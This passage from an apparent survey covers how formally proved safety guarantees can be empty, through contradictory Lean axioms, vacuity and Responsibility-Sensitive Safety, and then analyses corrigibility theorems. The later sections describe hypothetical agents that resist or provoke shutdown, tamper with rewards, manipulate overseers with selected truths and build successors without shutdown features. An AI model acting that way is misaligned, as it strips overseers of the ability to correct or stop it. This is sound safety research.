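### Axioms in place of proofs

The paper's `RewardModel` structure represents a utility function learned from people's comparisons of lotteries. Li declares an axiom that the model's preferences are complete and transitive if the dataset contains at least one comparison, the dataset never contains the same comparison in both directions, and the model agrees with every comparison in the dataset. Lean accepts axioms without proof.

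The axiom is contradictory, because the structure has a separate field for the model's preference relation. By default this relation compares expected utilities, but Lean lets the builder override the default. Suppose the data consist of one comparison, in which someone prefers heads for certain to tails for certain, and the builder supplies a relation that ranks heads above tails and holds for no other pair. This model meets all three conditions, so the axiom implies that its preferences are complete. They are incomplete, because the relation doesn't rank tails at least as high as tails. From this contradiction Lean can prove any statement, including that every AI system is safe.

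If the builder keeps the default, the axiom is true but redundant, because the preferences are then comparisons of real numbers, which are complete and transitive whatever the data contain. Li could have defined the relation directly from the utility function, outside the structure. The axiom would then be a theorem with a very short proof and no conditions on the data.

The contradiction does not affect the paper's main theorem. Its printed proof uses only earlier results about lotteries and the axioms of preference, which are fields of a structure and not Lean axioms. Anyone with the full code can confirm this with the Lean command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. However, the slip in the continuity axiom limits the printed theorem to agents that are indifferent between all lotteries, and any constant utility function represents their preferences. The usual continuity axiom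 removes this limit, because every utility function then generates preferences that satisfy the axioms. Li prints a proof that these preferences satisfy the independence axiom.

Another axiom in the paper is harmless. It asserts that a sample "preference oracle", which compares lotteries over four companies' shares, satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. This is true because the oracle is a placeholder that returns "yes" for every comparison, which makes it indifferent between all lotteries, and complete indifference satisfies those axioms. A short proof could have replaced the assertion. Both this axiom and the contradictory one assert that something belongs to a class without proving it, which is the same gap as the missing premise D(c). Lean accepts both, so an audit for empty theorems has to include the axioms.

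### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Some definitions of safe behaviour come with arguments that the behaviour is possible. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed one such definition for the car technology company Mobileye. They first considered requiring "absolutely safe" actions, which no accident can follow. A car on a motorway with other cars on every side has no such action, because any of them could swerve into it. It can avoid such situations only by staying parked. "Never be in an accident" is therefore unrealisable for a car in traffic.

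Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose an alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which starts from five common-sense rules. Drivers should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on their right of way. They should take care where they cannot see far, and should avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn these rules into exact definitions of a dangerous situation and of the "proper response" to it. They define a road user as responsible for an accident if it failed to make the proper response, so a car that always responds properly is by definition never responsible for an accident.

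"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" also argues that a proper response always exists. Without that argument, RSS would be safe only by definition. If the gap to the car in front becomes too small, the rear car must brake at no less than a minimum rate after a short response time, and the front car must not brake harder than a maximum rate. A car in the middle of a queue has both duties at once, and it can meet them because the minimum is lower than the maximum. If several cars ahead each limit its acceleration, keeping to the strictest limit satisfies them all.

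Small changes to the definitions would have broken this. If drivers also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, a car in a queue could have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found a real conflict of this kind where roads of different shapes meet. A car would have to follow the line of one road to respond properly to one neighbour, and the line of a different road to respond properly to another. They removed the conflict by defining each car's response as braking relative to its own route.

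They also prove that if all road users respond properly, no collisions happen. Two cars can collide only after their distance becomes unsafe, and from that moment the proper responses keep them apart. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof for cars that follow one another, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes each RSS rule as a condition that the car can check immediately, paired with a response that avoids a collision whenever the car starts it while the condition holds. The response is a witness that the car can still avoid a collision. In game terms, the condition picks out states in the winning region, and the response is a winning strategy from those states.

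For a car that follows another, the condition is that the gap exceeds

d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the highest acceleration of the rear car during that time, b is the rate at which it then brakes, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. Hasuo cites the values ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². If both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the calculation is as follows:

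- During the response time, the rear car covers 20 × 0.3 + ½ × 2 × 0.3² = 6.1 m and speeds up to 20.6 m/s.
- While braking, it covers 20.6² / 8 = 53.0 m.
- The front car stops within 20² / 16 = 25 m.
- The safe distance is 6.1 + 53.0 − 25 = 34.1 m.

The formula includes the response time because no car can brake at the same instant as the car in front. Without the response time, as Hasuo points out, the strategy would be unrealisable.

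The required following distance is sensitive to the braking limit B, which is an assumption about other drivers. If the front car were assumed to stop instantly, the rear car would have to keep 59.1 m away, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider incompatible with normal traffic. If B were only 5 m/s², 19.1 m would be enough. They want regulators to set values like B.

### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

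The main objection to RSS is that a car can avoid all blame and still hurt people. Suppose B is 5 m/s² and one car follows another at a distance of 19.1 m, both travelling at 20 m/s. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 m, which leaves the rear car 44.1 m to stop. If the rear car holds its speed for 0.3 seconds and then brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 46 m and will hit the front car unless it can swerve. The front driver is responsible for braking harder than B. If B were 8 m/s², the same collision would be the rear driver's responsibility, for following too closely.

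Pedestrians make the objection more serious. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian who waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian", and it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out when it is too close to stop. A careful human driver who saw a small child at the kerb would probably slow down anyway. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes a simulated collision between a car and a pedestrian in which one of them counts as behaving properly at every step.

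Sometimes neither party in a collision is responsible for it. Suppose a van swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary lorry, and the car behind, which could not see the lorry, hits it. RSS allows the car to assume that the van was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The van broke the rules but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that such accidents have no clear culprit. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) also notes that it is not obvious that every accident has a moment from which someone is to blame.

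Defenders of RSS can reply that no requirement about harm alone would be realisable, as the motorway example shows, so any achievable standard has to assume some limits on how other people behave. RSS is also stricter than a bare rule about blame. A car must brake for a pedestrian who crosses on red if there is room to stop, it must try to compensate for other drivers' mistakes, and pedestrians have priority on residential streets. If everyone responds properly, there are no collisions.

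This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't justify calling a car that follows RSS "safe" without qualification. The guarantee of no collisions depends on how other road users behave, and it can also fail for technical reasons. *Vision Zero* (2019), which applies RSS to driver-assistance systems, lists several things that can still cause accidents, including hardware failures, sensing errors and software bugs. Measuring how often the assumptions fail requires data from real roads.

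The proofs also cover only the situations for which someone has written a rule. Hasuo defines a compliant journey as one in which, at every moment, either the condition of some rule holds or the car is carrying out a response that it started while the condition held. Every compliant journey is free of collisions, but a car that enters a situation without a rule is no longer on a compliant journey, and the number of situations is huge. It is also hard to tell by reading the rules whether they are consistent with each other. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that the original paper states the rules in equations of motion rather than in a formal logic, which makes their consequences hard to derive. *Algorithmic Ethics* restates the rules as obligations and permissions.

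### What a good definition contributes

RSS replaces "drive safely", which nobody could prove, with conditions that a car can check and engineers can prove things about. It also makes disagreements explicit. Someone who thinks that cars should slow down for children at a red light can propose a different assumption about pedestrians and calculate how much it would reduce cars' speed.

The structure `SafeExplorationPolicy` could be useful in the same way if the safety values v and the threshold θ were parameters fixed before anyone starts to build a policy. The builder could then no longer choose them to suit the policy. The definition would have an instance exactly when every state has at least one action with v(s, a) ≥ θ. If every state has such an action, a policy that always chooses one qualifies. Conversely, a qualifying policy gives some action positive probability in every state, and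 that action must meet the threshold.

To apply this theorem, engineers must justify v as a measure of real danger, remove or repair the states without an acceptable action, and show that the deployed policy is an instance. The last task can fail because many policy networks end in a softmax layer, which gives every action a positive probability. Such a network meets the guarantee only if every action in every state is safe. Otherwise, engineers have to block the unsafe actions by some other means.

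## Checking whether a proved guarantee covers any system

Li's structures are one example of a wider problem, which is that Lean doesn't check whether anything meets a theorem's premises. Its kernel, the small program that checks every finished proof, verifies only that the conclusion follows from them. Suppose a theorem about a car assumes that the car's response time is below 0.3 seconds and, two pages later, that it is above 0.5 seconds. Since any statement follows from a contradiction, Lean accepts a proof that the car never crashes, even though the proof doesn't apply to any car.

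### Vacuity in model checking

Hardware engineers met the same problem in the 1990s. The arbiter's rule, G (r → F g), requires that every request eventually gets a grant. If a mistake in the model keeps requests from ever arriving, the rule holds on every trace and the model checker reports a pass. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM called such a pass vacuous. They reported that about 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

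Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later gave a general definition, under which a system satisfies a formula φ vacuously if φ has a part ψ that any formula could replace and the system would still satisfy φ. For the arbiter, it is enough to replace F g with "false", because if G (r → false) holds, so does G (r → anything). G (r → false) means that no request ever arrives. If the model checker confirms it, the original pass was vacuous. If not, the checker prints a counterexample, a trace with a request in it. Since the original rule holds, that request is also granted, so the trace gives the engineer an example where the rule applies and is met.

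Some vacuous passes are desirable. The rule "if the robot reaches the Quay, it leaves at the next step" holds vacuously for a delivery robot that never leaves the Shed, and its owner wants it to avoid the Quay. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not regard every vacuity found in real projects as a problem, and that some definitions of vacuity take a lot of computation to check. When a rule passes vacuously, someone has to decide whether the missing event should have been possible.

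These definitions need a finished system, but *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* extends them to a specification that nobody has implemented yet. It calls a specification inherently vacuous if some mutation turns it into a simpler one with the same meaning. This happens exactly when every system that satisfies the specification does so vacuously. For example, if a specification contains both "every request gets a grant" and "no request ever arrives", removing the first rule does not change its meaning.

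### Contradictory hypotheses in Lean

Contradictory premises in real Lean code are usually harder to spot than two incompatible response times, and one half of the contradiction may lie in a library's definitions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a case from CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems for testing AI provers. The problem concerns an infinite word made of the letters a and b, whose smallest period N is greater than 2ⁿ. An early Lean version expressed "smallest" by requiring that no N′ < N is a period of the word. But 0 is less than N, and under the definition in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, every word has period 0, because shifting it by 0 changes nothing. No word meets the hypothesis, so a prover could solve this Olympiad problem with a short proof by contradiction, without addressing the actual question.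 Requiring N′ to be positive removes the contradiction, and the benchmark's developers have since corrected the statement.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 statements in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checkable certificate. These 398 include 199 axioms, all in one benchmark, and 79 counterexamples to statements that provers were supposed to prove, so most are not contradictory hypotheses. The versions overlap, so the totals do not give an error rate.

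Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, found a contradiction that few readers would notice. Their AI agents were translating a standard online reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. One of its results describes the zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z), a function used in optics. The Lean version had these two hypotheses, among others:

- The sequence z₀, z₁, z₂, … includes every zero of C whose real and imaginary parts are both positive.
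- The real parts increase from each zero to the next.

It follows that z₀ has the smallest real part of all these zeros. But if x + iy is a zero of C, so is y + ix. C has zeros near 1.74 + 0.31i and 2.65 + 0.25i, and the imaginary parts of later zeros in this sequence shrink towards 0. Swapping the real and imaginary parts gives zeros whose real parts are arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero has the smallest real part, and no sequence meets both hypotheses.

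The reference work orders the zeros by absolute value instead. A correct Lean version has to leave out the mirror images, for example by listing only zeros whose real part exceeds their imaginary part. Requiring the absolute values to increase would not be enough, because a zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value.

A mechanical test exposed the fault, which every other method in the study had missed, including the language models that compared the Lean statement with its source and rated it faithful. The proof had also compiled. Mei and Douglas replace the theorem's conclusion with an opaque statement, `VacQ`, about which nothing is known, and compile the same proof again. If it still compiles, the proof does not depend on the original conclusion, most likely because it derives a contradiction from the hypotheses. The test resembles Kupferman and Vardi's replacement of F g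 with "false", but applies to a proof instead of a system.

The test needs a finished proof and can miss contradictions. If a proof splits the conclusion "A and B" into two parts and then derives each from the contradictory hypotheses, it no longer compiles with `VacQ` in place of the conclusion, because `VacQ` cannot be split. Mei and Douglas also flag statements that Lean can prove by trivial methods. This causes many false alarms because some good statements are true by definition. On three outside datasets, 21 of the 39 flags from their vacuity checks were false alarms.

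### Witnesses, axioms and planted errors

An example that satisfies all the premises, called a witness, proves that they are consistent, whereas failing to find a contradiction does not. An author who had tried to construct a witness for the CombiBench problem would have failed at N′ = 0, whichever periodic word they started from.

Witnesses can be hard to construct. Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (2026), in *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56*, proved that all curved spaces of a certain kind are highly symmetric, and checked much of the argument in about 240,000 lines of Lean. The code contains around 500 definitions of its own and takes up to 17 published results as hypotheses. They note that the theorem would be empty if no space fit the definitions, or if one of the published results were false as formalised, because nobody could then supply that hypothesis.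 Geometers know of spaces that ought to fit the definitions, but nobody has yet constructed one in Lean. Daura Serrano and colleagues consider constructing one more important than proving more of the published results.

Until then, their evidence is indirect. When the code still relied on 48 published results, they had GPT-6 Astra spend several hours trying to refute one of them or to prove a stronger theorem they believed was out of reach. It did not prove the theorem, but it found wrong claims in two of the results. One was a faithful translation of a published statement that was itself wrong. They corrected both and later proved most of the 48 in Lean. This work makes an undetected contradiction less likely, but only a witness would show that the definitions fit some system.

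Premises can also enter a proof as axioms, which the Lean command `#print axioms` lists. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Any other axiom in the list needs an explanation. The command would not have exposed the faults in the Fresnel and CombiBench statements, because their contradictory hypotheses are in the theorems themselves.

One way to measure what such checks catch is to plant errors and count how many they find. Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, built a system in which a language model explores a game with unknown rules, writes down the rules it infers, and proves theorems about them in Lean. A typical theorem is that no sequence of moves can win a level within a given budget. They planted errors in three such models and compared a simple checker written in Python with their full procedure, which uses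 Lean and a separate audit of the theorem statements:

| Planted error | Caught by the Python checker | Caught by Lean and the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid proof certificate | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Python and Lean models that differ | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Reversed bound | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Vacuous theorem statement | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Wrong rule in the model | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Wrong goal or model version | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

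In the six vacuous statements, either the premises were unsatisfiable or the set of starting states was empty. The audit flagged all six, and Lean's kernel rejected none of them.

Six cases are a small sample, and the same researchers designed the audit and planted the errors. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) give a reason for caution in *Bounded Loops*, a study of automatic checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. They found 47 checks that passed when the thing to be checked was missing, so an agent could pass by deleting its work. After repairs, the checks caught all 209 planted errors, but when the researchers planted errors of new kinds, the checks missed 23.3% of them.

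### A trivially true condition in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. The proof consists of 175,187 Lean files. J. L. Nielsen soon objected that it relies on a geometric condition, `anyGeometry`, which the files define as "true". Everything meets such a condition, so Nielsen concluded that the files prove only a tautology.

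Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, compiled the files, which took 52 hours on a 20-core machine. The final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis exactly as Mathlib states it, and its proof depends only on the three usual axioms. Schiller then traced all 1,478,219 items that the proof mentions directly or indirectly. They include the trivial condition `anyGeometry` but not the more demanding `geoOf`, as Nielsen had said. The proof establishes `anyGeometry` in one step and passes it along inside larger records, but Schiller found no place where the proof extracts any information from it.

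Nielsen's conclusion does not follow, because a trivially true premise and an unsatisfiable one have opposite effects on a theorem with conclusion P:

- "False implies P" holds for every P, so a proof of it is no evidence for P.
- "True implies P" is equivalent to P, so a proof of it is as good as a proof of P.

A theorem therefore applies to nothing if its premise is unsatisfiable, but its conclusion is fully proved if the premise is trivially true. The final theorem about the zeta function has no geometric premise. A lemma with contradictory premises could not have undermined its proof, because using the lemma would require proving those premises.

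Nielsen also objected that the proof defines a "height" by an explicit formula instead of deriving it from geometry. Schiller replies that one may define a proof's intermediate quantities in any convenient way. For example, to show that 2xy ≤ x² + y², one can define H as (x² + y²)/2 and prove that xy ≤ H. The inequality then follows trivially from the definition of H, but it is still true.

Others have checked the proof without relying on Schiller's build. Schiller cites reports that several independent checkers accepted it, and that one separately written kernel went through 1,484,729 declarations without finding an error. The proof is valid, although its geometric names imply more than the code contains. Schiller did not find out which part of the code forces the zeros onto the line.

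A guarantee can also be worthless because its *conclusion* is trivially true. For example, proving that "every reachable state is safe" is useless if the code defines "safe" as "true". A formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis avoids this problem if it uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which many people have reviewed. A theorem about AI safety is more likely to use definitions that its author wrote specifically for it, so a reader has to check every definition on which the final statement depends.

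### Valid proofs about the wrong system

None of these checks compares a model with the world. The audit by Pan and colleagues missed all 18 wrong rules, and their system also made such mistakes unprompted. In one experiment, they set the budgets of two game levels one unit below the true minimum cost of winning. In all six runs, the system produced a valid Lean proof that the level was unwinnable under the rules it had learned. But two runs proved minimum costs that were too high, 20 instead of 19 and 47 instead of 36. The first run had not learned that a block can collect fuel by growing onto it. A player could win that level with a budget of 19, but the rules learned in that run would have given a valid proof that it was unwinnable. That proof would not have been vacuous, because those rules allow plenty of play.

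Once Pan and colleagues told the system that a more efficient win existed, it found the faulty rules through further play and proved correct bounds. To test whether it helps to know which rules a proof uses, they also planted a wrong rule and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a move where the game behaved differently from the model. It succeeded in 17 of 63 runs without a list of the rules used, in 32 with the list, and in 35 when they told it which rule was wrong. A list of premises is therefore useful even when nobody knows which of them is false, provided someone can test them.

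Pan and colleagues could also compare the final proofs with the program that runs the game, whereas no such program exists for a mine or a motorway. After some repairs to the models and proofs, they showed that five of the six impossibility results carry over to the real game. The argument in the sixth does not carry over, although the minimum cost reported in that run was correct.

A witness for realisability has to be a strategy, but a strategy defined in Lean may be impossible to build. For example, a few lines using `Classical.choice` can define a function that correctly answers whether any given program halts. Lean requires the label `noncomputable` on this definition, but many harmless definitions about real numbers carry the same label.

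A witness may also be easy to build and useless, like the delivery robot that stays in the Shed forever.

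## Corrigibility: is there an agent that meets the requirements?

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by its overseers, without resisting or manipulating them. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist, because it can rarely achieve them once it is off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned the idea into a small specification about a shutdown button. They assume that the programmers have a utility function U_N, a numerical score for outcomes that describes the agent's ordinary task but may contain mistakes. The aim is to build a new utility function U, so that an agent that maximises the expected value of U meets five requirements:

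| Short name | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Obedience | The agent shuts down if someone presses the button |
| No prevention | It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button |
| No provocation | It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone to press it |
| Successors | It builds other agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too |
| Usefulness | Otherwise, it maximises U_N |

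A machine that does nothing would meet every requirement except usefulness. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that meets all five requirements. That leaves open whether the requirements contradict one another, whether some agent in a mathematical model meets them, and whether anyone could build such an agent.

### Utility indifference

In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The obvious design scores outcomes by U_N if nobody presses the button and by another function, U_S, which rewards shutting down, if someone does. If carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2, the agent will give up some utility to keep the button unpressed. If shutting down is worth 50 instead, it will give up some utility to get the button pressed, and an agent that cannot reach the button might do something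 harmful so that the programmers press it.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed a way to balance the two. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. A capable AI would try to seize the detonator, unless it did not care whether the explosion happened. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the score after a press is U_S plus a correction that depends on the agent's first action a:

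f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

E is the expected value. With this correction, the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. It shuts down after a press and never gives up any U_N just to make a press more or less likely.

However, the agent fails the successors requirement. Suppose it is writing control software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey shutdown commands would lower U_N by 1 unit. Machines that ignore a shutdown command would reduce U_S by 1,000 units. The agent still leaves the feature out, because f compensates it for the whole loss of 1,000.

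The agent can also have a reason to press its own button. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] rises to 10. The correction gives the agent 10 on tails as well. It therefore builds the arm, and for the same reason it would dismantle an arm that pressed the button on heads.

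Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of conditional reasoning might fix the coin problem. The problem with successors looked harder because it comes from the compensation that makes the method work. They also doubted that penalties for deception and manipulation would help, since an agent with a reason to manipulate people would look for ways to do it that the penalties don't cover. All of this shows that one family of utility functions fails to meet the requirements, but it doesn't prove the requirements inconsistent.

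Later proposals change the design or the requirements. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. This design deliberately gives up indifference to the shutdown button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that the resulting agent meets every requirement except the one about successors, and offers an extension to address that one.

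### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves more general results, which do not assume that the agent maximises expected utility. They concern its preferences over lotteries between possible futures. In the setting of the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists six premises:

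- The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of getting the better of two lotteries.
- If it is indifferent between two lotteries, it does not care how probability is divided between them.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices.
- It is indifferent between futures that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button.

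Suppose such an agent prefers the lottery it faces if the button stays unpressed to the one it faces if the button is pressed, and that interfering with the button lowers the chance of a press from 50% to 10%. Interfering raises the agent's chance of getting the lottery it prefers from 50% to 90%, so it interferes. The last premise ensures that the interference itself does not count against this choice. An agent with the opposite preference tries to cause a press.

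The Second Theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed. According to the Third Theorem, agents patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices now to influence whether it is pressed later, and more patient agents will sacrifice more.

So an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley looks for a solution by going through the conditions. On a first look, he finds none for which it is clear both that a useful agent could be trained to violate it and that violating it would help.

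His later proposal gives up completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them. An agent that is exactly indifferent between a short future and a long one will prefer the long one if a single coin is added to it, but an agent with a *preferential gap* between them may still have no preference. Under the proposal, the agent has preferences only between futures of the same length. It prefers three coins in five steps to two in five steps, but has no preference between one coin in two steps and 100 coins in five. It therefore lacks the preference that leads to interference in the First Theorem.

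### The objection about manipulation

Thorstad mainly objects to the premise that the agent doesn't care whether it manipulated the button. A dog that wants to eat something it has found may still drop it when its owner tells it to. Similarly, an agent that respects people's wishes need not be indifferent between obeying a shutdown request and defying it. The request is also evidence that continuing would do harm, which may change what the agent wants.

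Thorstad reports Thornley's reply that an aversion to manipulating the button would be hard to train. Thorstad answers that engineers would need to train this aversion only if the agent were otherwise inclined to ignore people's requests, which the theorem does not establish. This seems right about the theorem. An agent with the aversion is easy to define by subtracting a large penalty for interference. But a trained aversion would have to cover all of Thornley's examples of interference, which include threats, promises, the agent copying itself to new servers and blocking access to its power supply. The theorem cannot show how well training would do that.

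The argument that a request is evidence also has limits. In the original off-switch game, an assistant that shares the human's goal but is unsure what that goal is benefits from letting the human decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that even with a rational human, such an assistant may avoid shutdown when each of them can see only part of the situation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that deference weakens if the human is irrational or the agent is overconfident about its goal.

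Researchers have at least trained agents using Thornley's proposal. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The researchers rewarded agents for varying the length of the game and for collecting as many coins as possible in the time available. The agents came close to the maximum on both measures. With two possible lengths, the ideal agent delays shutdown half of the time, which is not quite the same as leaving the button alone.

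Thorstad's second objection is that such agents lose performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An agent that chooses each length half of the time averages 50.5 coins, when it could get 100 by always choosing the long game. It still receives the maximum usefulness score, because Cullen and colleagues compare the coins it collects with the most it could collect for each length. Whether the trained agents count as witnesses for the whole specification therefore depends on what "otherwise pursue goals competently" means.

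### Nayebi's impossibility result

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starts with an agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward. Discounting means that each reward counts for γ times as much as the same reward one step earlier, with γ between 0 and 1. The environment includes:

- a shutdown action, after which every reward is 0
- a tampering action, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest ordinary reward
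- catastrophic states, which people want to avoid but which earn a positive reward.

The agent does not shut itself down if it expects a positive total reward from continuing. It also tampers whenever it can. If ordinary rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.9, honest work earns at most 10 in total, while tampering that yields a constant reward of 3 earns 30. The agent will also bring about a catastrophe if that is the only way to get a large enough reward. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function meets all five requirements in every environment of this kind.

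Much of this result follows from how the environment is set up, because tampering yields more reward whatever reward the designer chooses. The result also assumes that the agent values forged rewards as much as real ones. An agent that evaluated tampering by its current goal would expect to gain nothing from it.

Nayebi's solution gives the agent five separate utilities, ranked by importance. The setting is a one-round version of the off-switch game. The agent can act at once and disable the off switch, propose an action and wait, or switch itself off. It can also send messages. If it waits, the human replies "on" or "off".

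| Utility | Score |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off |
| U₂, switch access | Minus the change in the expected chance that the off switch works |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if everything the assistant says is true, otherwise −1 |
| U₄, low impact | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary goals, from −1 to 0 |
| U₅, task | The value of the outcome, from −B to B |

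The assistant maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where the weights decrease from α₁ to α₅ and stay above 0. They must also satisfy three conditions, which Nayebi calls weight gaps:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

Here c is the size of the smallest nonzero impact penalty. Nayebi's first theorem is that every optimal assistant then waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and incurs no impact penalty. It maximises the task utility subject to these constraints. The requirement about successors does not arise in a single round.

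### The weight gaps in numbers

Suppose task outcomes range from −10 to 10, so B = 10, and the smallest impact penalty is 0.1. The weights 1,000, 800, 500, 400 and 1 then satisfy all three conditions, because 1,000 is more than 500 + 200 + 10, 500 is more than 200 + 10, and 400 is more than 200.

Suppose an unapproved action would achieve the best task outcome, worth 10, but would disable the switch and incur the full impact penalty. If the assistant waits instead, the human refuses and the task outcome is worth 0. The assistant tells the truth in both cases.

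| | All weights equal to 1 | Weights 1,000, 800, 500, 400, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without approval | −1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 10 = 8 | −1,000 − 800 + 500 − 400 + 10 = −1,690 |
| Wait, human refuses | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 1,000 + 0 + 500 + 0 + 0 = 1,500 |

The assistant acts under equal weights but waits under Nayebi's. Finite weights are enough only because B limits the value of the task. Without that limit, some task would outweigh any fixed penalty. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, therefore consider utilities in which some differences count infinitely more than others. *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the gap protecting shutdown "should be infinitely larger" than task utilities.

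Nayebi's assistant avoids the impossibility result because the off-switch game has no action that overwrites the assistant's reward. If the game had one, and the constant were large enough, the assistant would tamper too. In a revised version published in 2026, Nayebi writes that the gaps between the weights avoid the problem by making the sum behave like a strict ranking. The weights do not explain the assistant's behaviour, because a weighted sum is still a single reward.

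### Is the theorem true by definition?

The assistant waits because the first utility rewards waiting. Nayebi proves this by comparing the worst possible score for waiting with the best possible score for not waiting, which are 90 and −490 in the example. The first weight gap is exactly the condition that the worst score for waiting is higher. Obedience is built in more directly, because under the rules of the game the assistant switches off whenever the human replies "off".

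Nayebi also describes an agent, although the argument resembles one that makes a system safe by definition. With finitely many options, some policy has the highest expected score, so the policy in the theorem exists in the model. Designing an agent to be safe is no more objectionable than designing a door controller to obey its specification. Nayebi's assistant is a witness if it can always wait and still meet the other requirements.

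In simple cases, an agent can meet the one-round requirements as Nayebi formalises them. Suppose the assistant proposes to make tea, then says nothing more and waits for the human to decide. It tells no lies, so it scores +1 for truthfulness. If the switch and the auxiliary goals are unaffected whatever the human replies, the first four scores are 1, 0, 1 and 0, the highest possible.

The proof assumes that the assistant always has a truthful option with no impact penalty, but this assumption can fail. Suppose one of the auxiliary goals is to keep a battery charged, and every useful action drains it a little. In the numerical example, even the smallest impact penalty is 0.1 × 400 = 40 points, while the best and worst task outcomes are only 20 points apart, so the assistant would propose nothing useful. It would still be corrigible, but as useless as a delivery robot that never leaves the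 Shed.

Truthfulness also does not rule out manipulation. In the last step of the proof, the assistant chooses, from the truthful, low-impact messages, the one with the highest expected task utility given how the human will respond. It may therefore choose which truths to tell in order to get approval. That is helpful if the task utility is right, but corrigibility matters most when the task utility is wrong. Nayebi replies that the impact penalty blocks true but misleading statements that lead towards irreversible outcomes, but this does not cover misleading statements that lead towards reversible ones.

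To address the successors requirement, Nayebi extends the game to many rounds and adds an action that creates a new agent, which by definition inherits the five utilities. This meets the requirement for agents created through that action. But an assistant could use ordinary programming commands to write the control software for heavy machinery that concerned Soares and colleagues, and then only the other utilities would discourage the assistant from leaving out the shutdown feature.

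### Errors in the learned utilities

A real assistant would have to learn the five utilities, and would make mistakes. Nayebi's second theorem bounds the probability that it fails to wait, lies or incurs an impact penalty:

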